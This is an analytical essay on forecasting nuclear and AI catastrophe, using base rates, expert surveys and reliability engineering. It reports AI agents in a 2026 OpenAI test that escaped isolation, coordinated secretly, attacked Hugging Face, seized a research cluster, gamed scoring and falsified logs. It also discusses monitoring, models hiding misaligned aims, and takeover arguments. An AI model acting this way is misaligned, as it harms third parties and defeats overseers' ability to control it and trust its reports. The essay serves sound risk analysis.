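The table expresses each of the main forecasts as a constant annual chance, so 20% over ten years becomes 2.2% a year. The 1997 forecasts come from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. The rest come from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, which reports a 2024 survey and summarises three earlier ones: Senator Richard Lugar's (2005), the Project for Study of the 21st Century's (2015) and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (2022).

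| Year | Event | Who answered | Forecast | Annual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 11 proliferation experts | 29% | 0.68% |
| 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 23 other forecasters | 30% | 0.71% |
| 2005 | Nuclear attack by 2015 | 79 security experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015 | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 50 security experts | 5% | 0.2% |
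| 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 12 experts | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 88 superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 2024 | Deliberate detonation, other than a test, by 2030 | 110 experts | 1% | 0.18% |
| 2024 | Deliberate detonation, other than a test, by 2030 | 39 superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 110 experts | 5% | 0.25% |
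| 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 401 members of the public | 10% | 0.5% |

The experts' figures mostly fall as the event gets worse, as they should, but the table doesn't show that experts became less worried between 1997 and 2024, because the 1997 figures are means and the others are medians. In 2024 the middle half of the experts gave answers from 1% to 18.5% for 10 million deaths, and when answers are that skewed, the mean can be far above the median. The 2015 figure is also uncertain, because the same summary gives it as 5% over 25 years in the text and 6.8% by 2030 in a table, which would be nearly 0.5% a year.

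Some more recent surveys report the share of respondents who expect an event, not the probability they assign to it. According to *Global war fears rising among security experts*, a news report on an Atlantic Council poll, 40.5% of respondents expected a world war by 2035. About 48% expected at least one state to use nuclear weapons within ten years, though the report's wording makes this conditional on a larger war. Of the 25 foreign policy experts surveyed in autumn 2025 for the Democratic Initiatives Foundation's *The nuclear factor in the Russian-Ukrainian war*, 20 thought Russian nuclear use against Ukraine unlikely or impossible, and five thought it likely. These shares can't go in the table because if 48% of a group expect an event, the other 52% might put its chance at 45% or at 1%.

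### Forecasts whose deadlines have passed

Several of these forecasts have expired without nuclear use. In October 2022, as Russian forces were retreating, the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. The last column of the next table compares each forecast with a rival forecast of 1%, assuming we trusted the two equally beforehand.

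| Forecast | Stated chance | Brier score | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 experts: use by 2007 | 5% | 0.003 | 49% |
| 1997 experts: use by 2022 | 11% | 0.012 | 47% |
| Lugar survey: attack by 2010 | 10% | 0.010 | 48% |
| Lugar survey: attack by 2015 | 20% | 0.040 | 45% |
| Samotsvety: Russian use in Ukraine by October 2023 | 16% | 0.026 | 46% |

All five have good Brier scores, and none lost much trust. It would take 19 independent non-events to favour a forecaster who always says 1% over one who always says 16% by twenty to one. If Russia had used a nuclear weapon that year, that single event would have raised trust in the 16% forecast from 50% to 94%.

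Forecasts of very small probabilities are even harder to test. Kwong and colleagues report that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear explosion over London. Their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%. The month passed safely, but all eight had considered that almost certain, so the outcome gave almost no reason to prefer one estimate over another.

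The most alarming estimate of that year, the US agencies' even odds of Russian nuclear use, can't be scored. In the journalist Bob Woodward's account, the odds applied if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson, while in Bunn's version they applied if Crimea was threatened. Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson in November 2022 before they were encircled, so that condition was never met. The estimate still affected policy. After hearing it, President Biden reportedly spoke of "Armageddon", and American officials began warning Moscow about the consequences of nuclear use. Those warnings may have lowered the risk the agencies were trying to estimate.

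In the 1997 panel, the proliferation experts scored better than the other forecasters because they gave lower chances of nuclear use, 5% against 13% for the first ten years. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out in those years, the experts' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. They add that nobody can know whether the true annual risk from 1997 to 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without use would have been 28%.

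### Long-range forecasts that did resolve

Forecasts of events that sometimes happen provide better evidence about long-range skill. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked a total of 47 people how likely each country on a list was to openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about secessions and changes to national borders. They chose things that change slowly to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. Participants spent only about a minute on each country.

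The 25-year results were as follows, where lower Brier scores are better:

| | Nuclear proliferation | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| How often the event happened | 12% | 23% |
| Score for always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Non-experts' score | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Experts' score | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Experts on proliferation forecast more accurately than non-experts, but experts on borders had no such advantage. Over 25 years, the proliferation experts gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% from non-experts. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

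When experts put the chance of proliferation above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. This is a modest success, because all the positive cases came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, but it helps correct the idea that nuclear experts simply raise false alarms.

Using this record to choose between the two groups' forecasts of nuclear war hardly changes the long-run estimate. The experts put the chance of use by 2097 at 40%, and the others put it at 42%. It is also doubtful that skill at forecasting proliferation carries over to forecasting use. A decision to use a bomb could take hours, whereas building one takes reactors, centrifuges and years of work, which an expert can watch for.

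In 1997, people who considered deterrence fragile gave much higher chances of nuclear use, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.77 depending on the time horizon. Answers to a similar question in the 2024 survey had no significant link to forecasts. Experts who thought deterrence fragile again tended to give higher forecasts, but superforecasters who thought so tended to give lower ones.

Nobody can score forecasts for 2045 yet, so the 2024 survey also tested how well people could predict the median expert's answers, which in some earlier studies was a sign of accuracy. The results don't settle which experts to trust. The third of experts who were worst at guessing the median forecast of catastrophe had a median forecast of 25% themselves, compared with 2% for the best third, which could be a reason to discount the high forecasts. But the experts who were best at guessing their colleagues'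 answers about events before 2030 tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe.

### How far estimates of escalation differ

The years without nuclear use say almost nothing about whether a first use would escalate, so this is where expert judgment could help most. Kwong and colleagues tested it in three workshops in 2024, on conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country specialists and skilled forecasters. Each workshop considered four invented crises set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths. Participants then estimated the chance of moving up each of five steps:

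1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary uses nuclear weapons against a US state.

Participants could also estimate the chance of skipping steps. Multiplying the chances along each route and adding the results gave the probability that the crisis would end in an attack on a US state.

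For one of the Chinese crises, participants' estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant's figures implied an average wait of eleven seconds for such a war, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps explains part of this. If one person gives each step a 10% chance and another gives each 1%, their totals are one in 100,000 and one in ten billion, so a tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the outcome. Participants also disagreed about which path an all-out war would take. On average, each was over 70% sure of the path, yet the group named between five and eight different paths for every crisis.

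Expertise made no visible difference to the 36 participants' estimates. In the 2024 survey, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at five times the superforecasters' figure. The two results are compatible, because a fivefold gap between groups could easily go unnoticed among 36 people whose estimates varied so widely.

About two-thirds of the answers were optimistic about limiting a nuclear war. In these answers, a conflict was more likely to stop after the adversary's first use than after an American one, and least likely to reach a US state. Some of this optimism comes from the definition of use, which included any nuclear explosion outside the adversary's own territory. Participants thought the most likely first use was a test or demonstration, and few expected the United States to respond to that with a nuclear weapon. A war would be harder to limit after a strike on a city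 or an army.

### How the forecasts compare with the record

The rule of succession now gives a 1.2% chance of wartime use in the next year. In the first table, only the Lugar survey's estimate is higher. The others are lower, but several are for events much worse than a single use, so a fair comparison has to use estimates for the same event.

The 1997 panel comes closest, because it was asked about any use in combat. The record was then 52 years long, so the rule would have given a 16% chance of use within ten years, 32% within twenty-five and 49% within fifty. The proliferation experts' average answers were 5%, 11% and 29%. These imply that if nobody used a weapon by 2022, the chance of use in the next 25 years would be 18/89, or 20%, close to the 24% that the rule gave in 2022. The experts' estimate was therefore far below the rule's for the first 25 years, but only slightly below it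 for the next 25. This difference may mean little, because the answers had to be multiples of 10%. For the first ten years, about half the experts must have answered zero and the other half 10%.

The 2024 answers are harder to reconcile with the rule and with each other. The rule gave about a 7% chance of use between spring 2024 and the start of 2030. The median expert gave 1% for a deliberate detonation and 1.3% for one by a state that wrongly believed it was under attack. The median superforecaster gave 0.5% and 0.1%. Medians don't strictly add, but summing each group's two figures gives a rough total of 2.3% for experts and 0.6% for superforecasters.

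But the same people's forecasts of catastrophe imply a much higher chance of use than their direct forecasts do. The median expert gave a 5% chance of 10 million deaths by 2045, which would rise fourfold to about 20% after a deliberate detonation. If one use in five leads to a catastrophe, a 5% chance of catastrophe requires about a 25% chance of use by 2045, or 1.4% a year. The experts' direct forecasts of use come to only 0.4% a year. The superforecasters' chance of catastrophe would rise 6.7-fold after a detonation, which by the same reasoning requires a 0.8% chance of use a year, while their direct forecasts come to 0.1%.

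The respondents may have expected the danger to grow after 2030. Many people also probably find it hard to scale a small probability to the length of the period. Either way, an annual chance of nuclear use taken from this survey could be well below the rule's figure or slightly above it, depending on which answers it is based on.

### How much weight forecasters gave to non-use

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* also summarises the reasons respondents wrote down, grouped by the size of their forecast. The absence of nuclear use since 1945 is one of the main arguments for forecasts below 10%, but not for higher forecasts, for which respondents cited Putin, collapsing treaties, disinformation and rivalry between nuclear powers.

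Even people who cited the historical record seldom calculated anything from it. One put the probability below 1% because "in almost 79 years it has not happened once", and then mentioned about twenty close calls. Another looked at two twenty-year periods, found nothing close to 10 million deaths in either, and lowered a forecast from 6% to 3.5%.

A third respondent added up separate risks. The first two were 0.05% a year for accidents and ordinary tensions and 0.02% a year for terrorism, which together come to about 1.4% over twenty years. The respondent then assumed that the nuclear powers would have 38 new leaders in that time, each with a 4% chance of depression and, if so, a 1% chance that it would lead to a launch. This added another 1.5%. Half of the final 3% therefore came from a guess about leaders' mental health, and the respondent did not explain how the record supported the 0.05%.

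Mistakes about the time period could affect a forecast more than any of these guesses. One respondent assumed a close call every year, with about one in twenty ending in catastrophe, and gave the result as 5%. That is the risk for a single year, and the risk over the whole period to 2045 would be about 65%.

A respondent who gave a probability below 1% pointed out that the United States had accepted military defeat without using nuclear weapons. How governments acted under pressure is better evidence than a count of years, though this example concerns wars against enemies that could not retaliate in kind.

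Many of the low forecasts rely on the record of non-use, so they do not independently confirm it. Forecasts add information only where they draw on other knowledge, such as how warning systems work or what a particular government wants. The forecasters' written reasons suggest that their use of such knowledge varies greatly.

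## What the AI record so far can show

The argument from non-use has a counterpart in artificial intelligence. Companies have released increasingly capable AI systems for several years without a catastrophe. As with nuclear weapons, how much confidence this record supports depends on which event people have in mind and when they start counting.

Here, an AI catastrophe means that AI systems, or people using them, kill at least 10 million people, or that humanity permanently loses the ability to stop or correct AI systems acting against its wishes. Neither has happened. The 2024 survey used the same death toll to define nuclear catastrophe, so the absence of AI catastrophe should be compared with the absence of nuclear catastrophe, not with nuclear non-use. A dangerous capability is one that could make an AI catastrophe possible if other safeguards failed. Examples are guiding a novice through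 making a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computers without human direction.

### Three possible start dates

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to this technology, on 30 November 2022. Counting from then gives the longest record, but the first ChatGPT could hardly have caused a catastrophe, so the years without one from such a system are no evidence about the risk from a dangerous system.

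A second candidate is May 2025, when Anthropic, a rival developer, released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against misuse for biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes this as the first such deployment. A shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, explains that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed these protections. The date therefore marks when a developer could no longer confidently rule out a dangerous capability, rather than when one appeared.

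The third possible starting date is 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected partners, largely because it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage internal systems. The February date is better for assessing loss of control, because a model can do harm inside the company that built it. Someone could also start later, with OpenAI's Astra, a model on which the company paused work after it passed a "critical threshold" in cyber capability, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

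No catastrophe has occurred in the four years since ChatGPT. From that record, Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives a 1/6 chance of one in the next year, and the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance is about 53%. Whole years are too coarse for the shorter records, so the table uses Sevilla and Erdil's continuous-time version of the rule, which gives a chance of 1/(T + 1) for the next year after T years without a catastrophe.

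| Start of the count | Time without catastrophe | Chance in the next year | 95% zero-event bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4 years | 20% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 1.5 years | 40% | 86% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 8 months | 60% | 99% |

The third column is not a forecast, because with so short a record it mostly reflects the prior. Someone who began in 2022 with an expected risk of 1% a year, and one virtual success in Davidson's sense, would now put the risk at 1/104, or 0.96%. Four years without an event are only about one and a half times as probable at 1% a year as at 10%, so they are weak evidence for the lower figure over the higher one.

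Even months without an attack may be weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a group that got help with a biological weapon from a model in 2025 might still be working on it.

### Counting conversations

Four years is a short record, but people have had billions of conversations with AI systems in that time, so one could count conversations instead of years. If there have been 10 billion since 2022, to use an illustrative figure, and none has caused a catastrophe, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one will at about one in 10 billion, which seems very low.

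The chance of catastrophe per conversation is tiny, but the risk for next year depends on all of that year's conversations, and their huge number cancels out the tiny rate. If people have a quarter as many conversations next year as in the past four years together, the same rule gives a 20% chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe, which is also what counting years gave. If use is growing so fast that next year brings another 10 billion conversations, the chance is 50%.

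Most of those conversations were also never going to hurt anyone. A request for a recipe does not test whether a model would help make a weapon. Counting such requests as tests makes the real tests look safer, just as including harmless incidents in a list of nuclear crises makes the real crises look safer.

A catastrophe would also probably take many connected steps and repeated attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) distinguishes the risk of a single attempt by an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, from the risk of many attempts together. If an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success each time it tries something dangerous, a hundred attempts will probably all fail, but over 10,000 attempts it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

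### Reliability engineers and failure-free operation

Engineers faced the same problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what one can conclude from a program's record of running without failure. Without other evidence, Gott's formula gives a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing an even chance of running for another 1,000. By the same reasoning, after four years without an AI catastrophe, the chance of four more is even.

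The usual requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To have even odds that the software will run for a billion hours without failure, one would first have to watch it run that long without failure, which would take about 114,000 years. Other evidence can shorten the test, but then nearly all the confidence comes from that evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, needs nearly that much confidence before the test begins.

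In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. In the United States, 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so testing for those would take only a few million miles.

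Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls this calculation silly because nothing limits the fleet to a hundred, and 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would take 14 years. The objection is fair, and it applies even more to AI because developers can run enormous numbers of copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. With a million copies in use, such a fault would cause an error roughly every two days.

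Mass use is therefore an excellent way to find rare failures, as long as they do limited damage. Running more copies shortens the test but also makes the first catastrophe happen sooner, so mass use is a terrible way to find catastrophic failures.

### When the system keeps changing

These calculations assume that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Strigini, whom Jones quotes, accepts that this assumption is normally wrong but still finds the calculations useful, because a safety claim that fails even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

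The assumption is especially poor for frontier models, the most capable of their time. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was two months old when Mythos Preview overtook it. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* notes that Anthropic had put a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, on general release by 1 September. If the count restarts with every new model, and a model stays at the frontier for four months, the record never supports more than even odds of another four months.

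One could instead treat each release as a trial of the developer's methods and apply Laplace's rule, as Littlewood and Strigini do. After ten safe frontier models, a company would have an 11/12 chance that the eleventh is safe, and about an 8% chance that it fails. This estimate assumes the new model resembles the old ones, but Anthropic called Mythos Preview a larger jump in capability than most of its earlier releases.

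Reliability engineers prefer small changes, each left in service long enough to build up its own record, while AI developers do nearly the opposite. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini added that they had never meant to set one numerical limit for all software. The reliability anyone can claim depends on the system and the evidence available about it, which can include evidence other than time without failure.

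### Safety tests that find nothing

AI developers collect other evidence, mostly by testing models before release. Some researchers want them to assemble it into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. But a test that finds nothing is also just a series of trials with no observed failures.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no harmful answers should change anyone's mind. Suppose a model answers either one harmful request in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and testers try 520 requests, the size of a well-known public test set. If the model refuses them all, the odds that it has the higher rate fall by only 23%. If the two possible rates are instead one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, a clean result barely changes the odds, while one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

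Kaur sees value in testing. If a bad model would cause harm once in a hundred requests, 299 clean results keep the chance of wrongly passing it below 5%. Better tests help more than longer ones. If a skilled attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being safe, about as much as 4,400 clean results from an ordinary test set. The 90% and 10% are invented, though, and nobody has a collection of catastrophic models on which to measure the real rates.

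Published zeros can be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds that several developers' results are based on different kinds of counts. One of OpenAI's zeros came from repeated attempts at a single task, while one of Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with thirty attempts allowed at each. Neither can be used directly in the rule of three. A "0%" reported without the number of trials is even harder to interpret, because it may also have been rounded.

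*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for deciding when developers can stop testing. The method bounds the chance that the next input produces a kind of failure they have not yet seen. It requires the inputs to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, a condition that fails when attackers look for weak points.

Combining evidence can lower confidence in a conclusion when every piece has to hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that a model could not help cybercriminals. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. An argument with several independent lines of support for the same claim might need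 less confidence in each.

Some safety cases also need AI runs to be independent. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses a system's error rate to bound the number of harmful actions it could take in one run. The argument works only if runs are isolated and cannot coordinate, because otherwise small errors could add up across many runs. Agents at OpenAI broke this condition about a year later.

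### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and intended them to have no contact with one another or the internet. But roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

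Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scoring did not include the check they were trying to beat, so the attack could not have improved their scores. During the attack, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

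Earlier signs had appeared in May, when agents left their first messages for one another on the 12th and reached the internet on the 26th. One OpenAI team noticed some of this before the end of the month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool also raised an alert on 27 June. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI deleted their messages and closed the weakness they had used. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had solved the problem, but that two days after it resumed work the agents had found another way to communicate. Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that a repair may fail or add a new fault. Apparently, only a long further run without trouble can show that a repair worked.

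In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, the agents had also falsified the record of what they had done. The cases METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed others. AI failures are easier to overlook than nuclear explosions, and any count of them depends on how accurate the logs are and how well people or programs read them.

### A warning, or evidence of containment

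OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agrees in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and adds that it might be the last one we get. An optimist could answer that agents escaped their controls on a large scale and nobody died, which looks like evidence that the harm from such failures stays small.

Both readings have some merit, but the incident is much stronger evidence for the first. The harmless ending supports confidence only if whatever stopped these agents would also have stopped more dangerous ones. The attack faded on 12 July partly because a large share of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators, ended at once. METR does not know why they ended. Hugging Face cut off access on the 13th and announced the intrusion on the 16th. OpenAI's security staff did not begin the investigation that uncovered it until the 19th.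 The agents were also trying to get a better score rather than cause a catastrophe, so they would probably have killed nobody even if no one had intervened.

A rough calculation shows that the escape is much stronger evidence about a company's controls than its harmless ending is. Suppose an escape like this had a 60% chance of happening if the controls were weak and a 10% chance if they were strong. The escape then favours weak controls by six to one. Suppose also that an escape by agents with these aims had a 99% chance of ending without catastrophe under weak controls and a 99.9% chance under strong ones. The harmless ending then favours strong controls by only 1.01 to 1, which barely changes the combined ratio. The peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis was stronger evidence than this, because war was a serious possibility.

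The agents' own restraint is more interesting evidence for containment. Some recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others. But of 533 agents that had already been on the message board for some hours, more than 90% quickly joined in. Readers would probably most want to know whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but that was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

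OpenAI's best evidence is about safeguards it had not switched on. In tests after the incident, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The company also found that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it had improved that monitoring with hindsight, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. The first result is more reassuring about ordinary use, but it also means that millions of uneventful ChatGPT conversations are little evidence of what similar models do in a research laboratory.

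People can at least count incidents. If escapes on this scale happened once a year and one in a thousand led to a catastrophe, the annual risk would be 0.1%. If one in fifty did, it would be 2%. The July incident helps us estimate how often escapes happen, but it provides little evidence about how often they would lead to catastrophe. Similarly, Hellman could count the events that start crises but had to guess how often a crisis would lead to war.

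Fewer incidents would not necessarily mean less danger either, because a more capable model can misbehave less often but do more damage when it does. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-behaved model so far by almost every measure, and still rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

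## Whether a long safe run with AI would justify the same confidence

Suppose it is 2056, companies and governments have run dangerous AI systems for thirty years, and no catastrophe has happened. Laplace's rule would put the chance of one in the following year at 1/32, or about 3%, and the 95% zero-event bound would be 9.5% a year. Both figures are more than twice as high as today's figures for nuclear use. People in 2056 would probably feel safe anyway, and they could defend the feeling with an argument that does more than count years:

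1. The next AI systems will be the same kind of system as the earlier ones.
2. The earlier ones faced the hazards that matter.
3. If they had come close to a catastrophe, people would have noticed.
4. Whatever prevented a catastrophe is still working and will last.

Nuclear weapons meet these conditions only partly. Warheads do much the same thing today as they did in 1966, though more states own them. The Cold War gave states real occasions to use them, but no enemy has yet come close to conquering a nuclear-armed state. Everyone would know about a nuclear attack, but governments kept near misses secret for decades. Fear of retaliation and the norm against use have both lasted, but nobody knows how much longer they will. AI meets all four conditions less well than nuclear weapons do, and it falls furthest short on the first.

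### The eleventh generation

After ten safe generations of AI models, Laplace's rule gives the eleventh a 1/12 chance of catastrophe, which is hardly comforting. With a new generation every four months, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be 3/14, or about 21%.

Even this figure assumes that the generations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The assumption holds if an inspector, given the safety records of all eleven generations shuffled and unlabeled, could judge the eleventh just as well without knowing which one it was. That is roughly true of eleven airliners of the same design from the same factory, but not of AI models, because any inspector would want to know which model was the most capable.

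One could believe that the generations are probably alike without being sure. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the eleventh belongs with the earlier ten, and a 30% chance that it is the first of a new kind with a 10% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is

0.7 × 1/12 + 0.3 × 10% ≈ 8.8%

After a hundred safe generations, the first part would fall to 0.7%, but the second would still be 3%. People might conclude from a long run that new kinds are rare, which would lower the 30%, but the run could not lower the 10%, because no system of the new kind has run yet.

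In the extreme case, all the danger begins above a level of capability that no system has reached. The ten safe generations were then certain to be safe, whether a system above that level has a 1% or a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely at the start should still think so after any number of generations below that level. Survival really was certain in this case, unlike in the anthropic shadow, where people wrongly treat it as if it had been.

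A safe run rules out danger at the steps already taken, but this can raise the estimated risk of the next one. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak recounts an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Suppose the ladder has at most twenty rungs and any of them is equally likely to be the top. The chance that the first rung explodes is 1/20, but after ten safe rungs, the chance that the next one does is 1/10. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, ten safe trials lower the estimate from 1/2 to 1/12. The same safe run can therefore raise or lower the estimated risk, depending on the model. Barak thinks that experience with AI so far does not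 suggest such a ladder.

### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a particular condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts, as the risk of an asteroid strike does. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the size of a step risk doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes, and AI is perhaps the clearest example.

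With a state risk, years without a catastrophe are evidence that the annual risk is low, which is why we can learn from the nuclear record. They provide no such evidence about a step risk if the step has not yet been taken. For example, the absence of nuclear attacks before July 1945 was no guide to how safe the bomb would be.

The arrival of the bomb was also a step, and it went badly. The United States used its first weapons within a month of its first test, and the record of non-use begins only after that. Of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, only the first has used them. The United States was already fighting a world war, so its case is a poor guide to other steps. But anyone who compares AI with the years of non-use after 1945 assumes that the dangerous step is over.

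For superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, that step still lies ahead. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) predicts that the total risk will jump when someone builds it and then stop rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the system can prevent other catastrophes. Delay gives researchers more time to make the step safer, but the state risks keep adding up. Suppose other dangers add 0.2% a year, or about 2% over a ten-year delay. The delay lowers the total risk if researchers use it to cut the step risk from 10% to 6%, but not if they only cut it to 9%.

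Some of the danger from AI is a state risk. For example, someone could use a model to help make a pathogen in any year when a capable model is available. Thirty years without such an attack would be real evidence that one was unlikely, provided the models and the defences had stayed much the same. But those years would provide almost no evidence about the risk from the first system able to take power from people, if no such system had yet existed.

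### Whether the decisive attempt resembles the earlier ones

Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on this point. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from their book's online supplement, explains that developers have to align an AI (get it to want what they intend) before it is powerful enough to kill everyone. The alignment must still hold afterwards, in conditions nobody could test. Yudkowsky made the claim earlier in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that failure on the "first really dangerous try is fatal".

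They give the example of someone who is thinking of making a co-worker named Bob dictator of a country. A trial as mock dictator of a town would show little, because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. They also answer the complaint that their view ignores evidence by pointing to Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but would still have given wrong results for a payload sent at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in the orbit of Mercury.

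Barak replies that there will be many Bobs. One generation does an intern's work, later ones do a manager's, and perhaps one eventually becomes mayor of a real town. The disaster would come without warning only if all of them hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He thinks it much more likely that people would see increasingly large failures first. Humanity might explain those failures away and still suffer the disaster, but it would then have missed many chances to prevent it.

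Gradual progress isn't enough for this argument to work. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 0.01% and doubles with each generation. The risk never jumps suddenly, yet there is a 90% chance that the first ten generations are safe, and the eleventh carries a risk of about 10%. Counting catastrophes would give almost no warning, so Barak's case depends on smaller failures that people notice and understand.

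The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is fairly good evidence for his view, since AI agents misbehaved on a large scale, people found out and nobody died. OpenAI also overlooked or misjudged the signs for weeks. RAND (2026), the American research organisation, thinks that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. People would then have many more incidents to learn from, but they might also get used to them.

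A commenter on Barak's essay described how the failures could stop being visible. Suppose models with aims of their own can reliably hide them above some level of capability, X, but can seize power only above a much higher level, Y. Between X and Y, these models would have the same clean record as trustworthy ones. Researchers could study only the models that hide their aims badly, but would need methods that work on the ones that hide them well.

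Barak answers that the models must first pass through the levels below X, where people would catch some of them. Suppose a misaligned line of models had an 80% chance of at least one serious exposure on the way, and a sound line had no chance of one. A record without exposures would then be five times as likely with a sound line as with a misaligned one. But researchers have already found some deception in leading models, so nobody can appeal to a clean record. The evidence now depends on whether developers removed the cause of the deception or only trained the models not to show it.

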